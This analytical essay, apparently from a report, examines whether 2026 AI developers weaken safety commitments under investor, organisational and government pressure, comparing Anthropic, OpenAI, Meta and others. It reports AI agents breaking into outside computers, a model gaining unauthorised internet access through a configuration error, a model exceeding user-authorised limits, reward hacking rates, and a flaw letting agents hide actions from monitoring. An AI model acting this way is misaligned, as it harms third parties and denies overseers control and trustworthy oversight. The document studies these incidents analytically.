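Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, which a simple theory of goal displacement would not predict. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the company's response to incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models had broken into outside organisations' computers, but the effort had started in early April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

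The security team could direct the effort across the whole company, and the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had to ask executives for chips and accept their refusals.

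The move took a lot of Anthropic's staff time. If each engineer spent three months on it, the total would be about 37 years of work. But security also protects the company's most valuable property. Thieves who stole a model's weights could copy the product, and a leak of customers' data would drive business away. The case is therefore good evidence that growth doesn't always take priority in decisions about staff, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would make the same sacrifice to protect strangers.

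Anthropic's post also describes a problem that fits the organisational explanation. Developers train models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward the model for success. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them, although no one had decided that checking mattered less. Some environments allowed the model to earn rewards by cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

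Anthropic then froze changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It judged that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the July incidents. This account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to emphasise its repairs but also admitted mistakes that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

### A developer as an organism

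Some writers on AI safety forums compare a leading developer to an animal with shallow instincts for safety and a deeper drive to gain power and build more capable models. In their account, the safety instincts are real and often influence the company's behaviour, because acting on them usually requires little sacrifice. When one of them threatens the deeper drive, the company suppresses it. Its staff sincerely find reasons why this was the responsible choice, and people who can't accept those reasons leave.

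This model doesn't require anyone to be cynical. It also explains how a company can have sincere people and expensive safety projects throughout and still weaken its most important promises. Supporters cite OpenAI's refusal to give chips to its Superalignment team, the staff departures that OpenAI has seen, and Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Critics inside the industry reply that the model overlooks how much more delays hurt a developer than lost computing power. A developer can give a safety team 5% of its chips without losing much time, but a safety review that postpones a release by a month delays everything that follows. A safety team can therefore do a great deal of good with resources the company hardly misses. One objection is that a team allowed to do anything except slow down releases has been given those resources in exchange for not interfering.

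The critics have a better argument about the Superalignment promise. Breaking it brought OpenAI so much bad publicity that a company interested only in power would have kept the promise, made a smaller one or made none. Resentment after the board crisis explains the outcome more naturally. If so, the team lost its chips because of office politics, which is still an internal cause but not a coordinated pursuit of power.

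The model is also hard to refute, because almost any good deed can look like a small sacrifice or useful publicity afterwards. A fair test would estimate what the company stands to lose before the outcome is known. There would be strong evidence against the model if a developer delayed an important AI model while its rivals carried on, lost customers or funding as a result, and didn't restart early. A developer's support for a law that made its own voluntary promises binding would also count against the model. One supporter said he would think better of Anthropic if the Pentagon cancelled its contract over limits on military use, at great cost to the company, and Anthropic still remained among the leading developers.

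Anthropic's move of engineers in April fails to meet this standard because it was temporary and made commercial sense. OpenAI's slowdown in August also fails to meet it because it happened under heavy outside pressure. Both still count against the claim that companies sacrifice safety in every serious conflict, because each delayed work the companies wanted to do. A weaker claim, that companies sacrifice safety more often as its cost rises, remains plausible. But a profit-maximising company would do the same, so this pattern gives no special support to the idea of an organism.

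### Whether organisation is a separate cause

Internal processes may only pass on market pressure. When rivals improve, each chip is worth more in a new product, so using it for safety research means giving up more, even if the views of the people who set the budget haven't changed. Chen defended the merger of safety and research by pointing to faster releases. The Next Web reports that OpenAI described its reorganisation as streamlining ahead of its share sale, and that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". In these cases, the pressure comes from investors and competitors, and managers decide which parts of the company it affects.

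Michels's party suggests that an organisation's goals can be displaced without shareholders, although the party still competed for members and votes. Comparing companies under similar pressure is another way to test the account. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares and competing for the same business customers. Anthropic gave its security team priority over product work for several months, while OpenAI divided the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Market pressure alone wouldn't predict this difference, but Anthropic also had more cash relative to its needs and different founders, so internal organisation is only one possible reason.

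Zhu's counts of changes to safety frameworks suggest that age and size are not the main causes of drift. The share of changes that weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment was lower at Meta (46%) and Google DeepMind (58%), both part of large, established companies, than at xAI (65%), Anthropic or OpenAI. Fast hiring may matter more than age, since OpenAI and Anthropic have grown extremely quickly. That would fit the dilution of founding beliefs. The comparison is rough because it covers only written promises, and Meta had fewer strong ones to weaken.

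A fixed safety budget would separate internal causes of drift from external ones more clearly. Suppose a developer reserved 10% of its chips for safety research under a published formula that only an independent board could change. The research should survive periods of commercial pressure if routine budget decisions cause drift, but executives should soon ask the board to cut the percentage if market pressure is the cause. OpenAI's 20% promise might have provided such a test, but it had no formula, and the executives who needed the chips for other work decided how many the safety team received.

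## Comparing developers, and decisions that cost them money

If investors cause drift, the developers that most need outside money should drift most. If weak legal structures cause it, a developer with a legal duty to the public should keep its promises better than an ordinary company. Comparing seven developers gives a rough check on these predictions.

### Seven developers compared

Anthropic and xAI have raised large sums from outside investors in 2026. Anthropic's listing and the private share sale alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's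 July 2026 Index. The last column shows the share of changed promises that the developer weakened, removed or relocated, based on Zhu's count of revisions to safety frameworks.

| Developer | Need for outside capital | Who controls the votes | Legal purpose beyond profit | Grade | Changed promises that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very high | Its seven co-founders on most matters, while a trust elects four of seven directors | Public benefit corporation | C+ | 88% |
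| OpenAI | Very high | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | C | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | Low, because Alphabet's advertising pays | Alphabet's founders | None | C | 58% |
| Meta | Low, because its own advertising pays | Mark Zuckerberg | None | D+ | 46% |
| xAI | High | Elon Musk | None since 2024 | F | 65% |
| DeepSeek | Low in its early years, when its founder's hedge fund paid | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | None known | F | No full framework |
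| Mistral | High | Founders and private investors, in unpublished proportions | None known | F | No full framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two graded companies with a legal purpose beyond profit, have the two highest scores. If legal purpose had nothing to do with the grades, those two would still take the top two places about 5% of the time. But if five unrelated traits were checked, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one matched the top two this closely. The two companies are also alike in other ways, partly because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

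The two companies that need the most money score highest, which isn't what the investor explanation would suggest. Control by one person fits the grades slightly better. One man controls each of Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and they received a D+ and two Fs. But Mistral, which has no known controlling owner, scored lowest of all.

A simpler trait, whether a company returned the institute's survey, predicts the grades just as well. Axios reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it. The other four companies in the table did, and they hold the top four places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, or the answers may have given reviewers more to reward. Seven companies that also differ in country, age and business model are too few to separate these possibilities.

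The grades also do not measure drift, which is change over time. If one developer makes 100 promises and withdraws 40, while another makes 10 and keeps them all, the first has drifted much further but still has six times as many promises in force. In the extreme cases of Mistral and DeepSeek, the Future of Life Institute urges both to publish a full safety framework, so they have had almost nothing to weaken.

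The last column of the table is therefore almost the reverse of the grades. Of the promises they changed, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened a larger share than the other three developers with frameworks, despite their legal purposes. This fits the investor explanation, but the two companies also had unusually strong promises to weaken. xAI's promises were weak, yet its score still almost halved in a year. SpaceX's listing can't have caused that fall, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the shares began trading.

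Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker, launched in December by the safety company Gray Swan, of how models behave when they act on their own. One measure was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

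Gray Swan says it funds these tests itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so readers may want a second source before relying on OpenAI's first place. The results also don't favour any one explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their income from businesses that use their models to write software, and a model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product for those customers.

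### The main decisions of 2026

The institute also concluded that public statements by leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Decisions that cost a developer money are a better guide to its safety practice.

The table lists the main cases in date order. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is derived from The Tech Portal's figures for later quarters. OpenAI's October revenue comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

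| Date in 2026 | Decision | What the company gave up | Its revenue around that time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million over two years, and possibly much more | About $4.7 billion in the first quarter | The government labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training | Two weeks for models it meant to release, and longer for its largest planned run | A pace of about $40 billion a year (July) | OpenAI restarts the largest run on 28 August |
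| 11 September | OpenAI rules out listing in 2026 | The chance to sell shares to the public that year | A pace of about $50 billion a year (October) | It seeks private investors and still plans to list in 2027 |
| 15 September | Meta discloses that it delayed Muse | "Several months" | About $200 billion in 2025 | Zuckerberg uses the delay to argue that each company can set its own pace |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to 11 days of training, and three to seven weeks of sales of a new model | A pace of about $50 billion a year (October) | Training resumes on 1 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra is out by 19 November |

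### OpenAI's postponed listing

Sam Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment". He said work remained on alignment and on cooperation between the industry and governments. Estrada (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that this was the first on-the-record confirmation that the listing would have to wait.

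Safety can't be the whole explanation, because the plan to list in 2027 first surfaced in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Reports at the time attributed the delay to money. Altman wanted OpenAI to be worth $1 trillion when it listed and had refused to list sooner at a lower valuation. OpenAI later gave its own readiness as a reason. Stan adds that this history doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. Altman did give up the chance to list earlier, since OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that the company would list in 2027 "or sooner".

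OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. If it had published a prospectus in the autumn of 2026, it would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack while investigators were still finding other unauthorised activity by its agents. Private investors are fewer and can't sue over a public prospectus.

The cost to OpenAI of waiting is hard to estimate. Anthropic sold shares worth about 7.4% of its value in its public offering. If OpenAI had sold the same percentage at the $1.25 trillion valuation it later sought from private investors, it would have raised about $92 billion, almost two years of revenue at its October pace. But OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic, and public investors might not have paid that price. Share prices also fell that autumn. In early October, investors had talked of valuing Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, but it sold its shares at a valuation of about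 $1.1 trillion.

The decision counts slightly against the idea that investors dictate OpenAI's choices. Shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell when the 2027 date became known, but OpenAI kept to it. Otherwise the episode is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company that cared only about its share price might have done the same. Altman also made no commitment that anyone could check later. He said OpenAI would list when the business and society were ready, and the company will decide when that is. Two people told Reuters that by October OpenAI was hurrying to sign up private investors before Anthropic's listing.

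### Meta's delay

Three days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Mark Zuckerberg replied on X that companies could slow down on their own. He wrote that Meta had delayed shipping Muse, its personal AI agent, "for several months to focus on safety and security", and had not first asked others to do the same. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a report in Telugu, reproduces the post in English.

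The delay is at least consistent with sincerity. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so no investor could have forced him to wait, and several months is a long time in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. But the post was conveniently timed. He was arguing against a shared slowdown, and the delay was his main evidence that Meta didn't need one. He didn't give the original release date or say what problems Meta fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta did extra safety work or the product was just late.

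Zuckerberg himself also gave a self-interested reason for developers to work on alignment. People won't use agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote, and companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He expects any developer that neglects alignment to fall behind. This is close to Tsoy's model, in which firms pay for safety because accidents hurt their own business. The argument applies to an agent that deletes its user's files or spends their money, because the user will complain and may sue. It applies much less to a model that helps someone harm a stranger.

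Meta can afford to wait more easily than any other developer compared here except Google DeepMind. It earned about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so releasing its agent late cost it future sales but almost no current income. The delay counts against the claim that competition forces every developer to release as soon as it can, but it is only weak evidence of what a developer with large bills and no business besides AI would do.

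Meta did not turn the delay into a rule. By the institute's account, Meta had already weakened its pledge to pause at specified danger thresholds, so a future delay would depend on Zuckerberg's judgement. His one new commitment was to devote the "significant majority" of Meta's computing power to serving people and less to AI that improves itself. Outsiders could partly check this if Meta published how it divides its chips. The commitment also suits Meta commercially, because its income depends on serving billions of users.

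### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's delays are better documented, because the company described them at the time and outsiders have seen some of the results. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened the isolated environments in which it trains models and began monitoring more of their activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that some larger runs for later versions of Astra waited longer, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments after it restarted the biggest one.

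The stricter controls did not prevent another incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Most reports date the incident to 20 September, though NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI barred these models from the internet during training and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found flaws the company had not known about and says it has fixed.

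At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). According to the Wall Street Journal, internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

The cost to OpenAI was moderate. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so customers waited about three to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI was earning almost $1 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, a seven-week delay cost about $340 million, or 0.7% of a year's sales. The true cost may be higher. In October OpenAI told investors to expect annualized revenue of $70 billion by the end of December, but at the end of November it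 was still about $50 billion.

A company interested only in profit could easily have accepted that cost. If another incident like the Hugging Face attack would cost OpenAI $10 billion in lost business, lawsuits and new restrictions, holding back the model would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an incident by more than 3.4 percentage points. That is a modest requirement for a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests of whether it obeyed limits. Business customers would also have been the first to suffer from an agent that exceeded its instructions.

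Some evidence also supports the sincere reading. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases, which few companies would choose to advertise shortly before selling shares. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. In Gray Swan's later tests, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes less often than any other model. The delay may therefore have produced a better model, which someone who cared about safety would want and customers would pay for.

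This episode is evidence that race dynamics are weaker than the simple two-developer game suggests, because OpenAI held back a finished model while its rivals kept working. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general ability and trailed it by three points on another. OpenAI did not fall far behind, and it may have expected that it wouldn't. A developer that can lose a few weeks and still catch up isn't in a winner-take-all race.

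However, OpenAI largely decided for itself when the pauses ended. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

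OpenAI has replaced the emergency pauses with a few firmer practices. For example, it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a rule that evaluators could check. Oversight of the reviews is less definite. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are adequate, and Zhu often found such optional wording in place of a firm promise. Competition could also quickly undo some of these gains, because a 2025 clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release.

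### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of military terms is harder to explain by self-interest, because the people it protects are mostly not customers. The US Department of Defense wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. After talks broke down in late February, defence secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude.

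The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, which was roughly 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when it refused. But the company knew it could lose more than the contract, because Amodei had written publicly the day before Hegseth's announcement that officials were threatening the designation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers and also work for the Pentagon. If the dispute had cost Anthropic 10% of its sales, the loss at that quarter's pace would have been about $1.9 billion a year, or 19 times the yearly value of the contract.

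Anthropic has not visibly lost that much. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and Axios reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. This supports the self-interested reading, in which Anthropic gave up a small contract but gained valuable publicity and reassured staff who had joined for its mission. But Anthropic could hardly have relied on this result. According to Nolan, it warned in its prospectus that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

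Anthropic sued over two designations that Hegseth had made under separate laws on 3 March, and the courts split.

| Law | Court and date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence procurement law in Title 10 of the US Code | Federal district court in California, August | Anthropic won | The law requires a hostile motive, and the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly |
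| The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September | Anthropic lost by two votes to one | The law requires no hostile motive, and Hegseth's concern about reliability was reasonable |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on the government's evidence about two episodes. Claude had declined to help some researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break its rules for using the model. The Pentagon feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge thought that the 2018 act also required malice. Under the majority's reading, other developers' limits on how customers use their models can also become evidence that those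 models are security risks.

Some of the cost of the ruling also falls on Anthropic's customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors who use Claude in federal work risk breaching their contracts or having to replace the model at short notice. A contractor that also has private customers may find it simplest to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

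Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported Anthropic's request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before the formal determination and found reasons for it afterwards. They also warned that no company can keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Their argument describes a cause of drift that none of the six explanations covers. A government can push a developer to weaken its commitments as effectively as an investor or a rival can, and it has legal powers that they lack.

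Anthropic's refusal counts against the strongest version of the investor explanation, because the company accepted a public fight with the US government while it was raising very large sums and its largest backers were Pentagon suppliers. It also counts against strong race dynamics, because Anthropic refused even though a rival was ready to step in. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Critics say that agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens, though OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

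Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in the same week and is hard to reconcile with its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Jared Kaplan had defended the rewrite by arguing that pausing training alone would help nobody while competitors went ahead. The same argument would have justified signing the Pentagon's terms, since OpenAI was willing to do the work. One possible explanation is that a company may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong even when refusing won't prevent it, while a pause in training makes sense only if it reduces the danger. Another is that Anthropic gave way when the cost threatened its whole business, but not when the known cost was 0.5% of its revenue.

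The second reading is less flattering and fits, imperfectly, the view that companies keep safety commitments until they become expensive. The designation could have been very expensive, and Anthropic has kept both limits in spite of it. But Anthropic once banned military uses of its models, and it had already drifted from that position to these two limits before the Pentagon asked it to go further. The Index's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.
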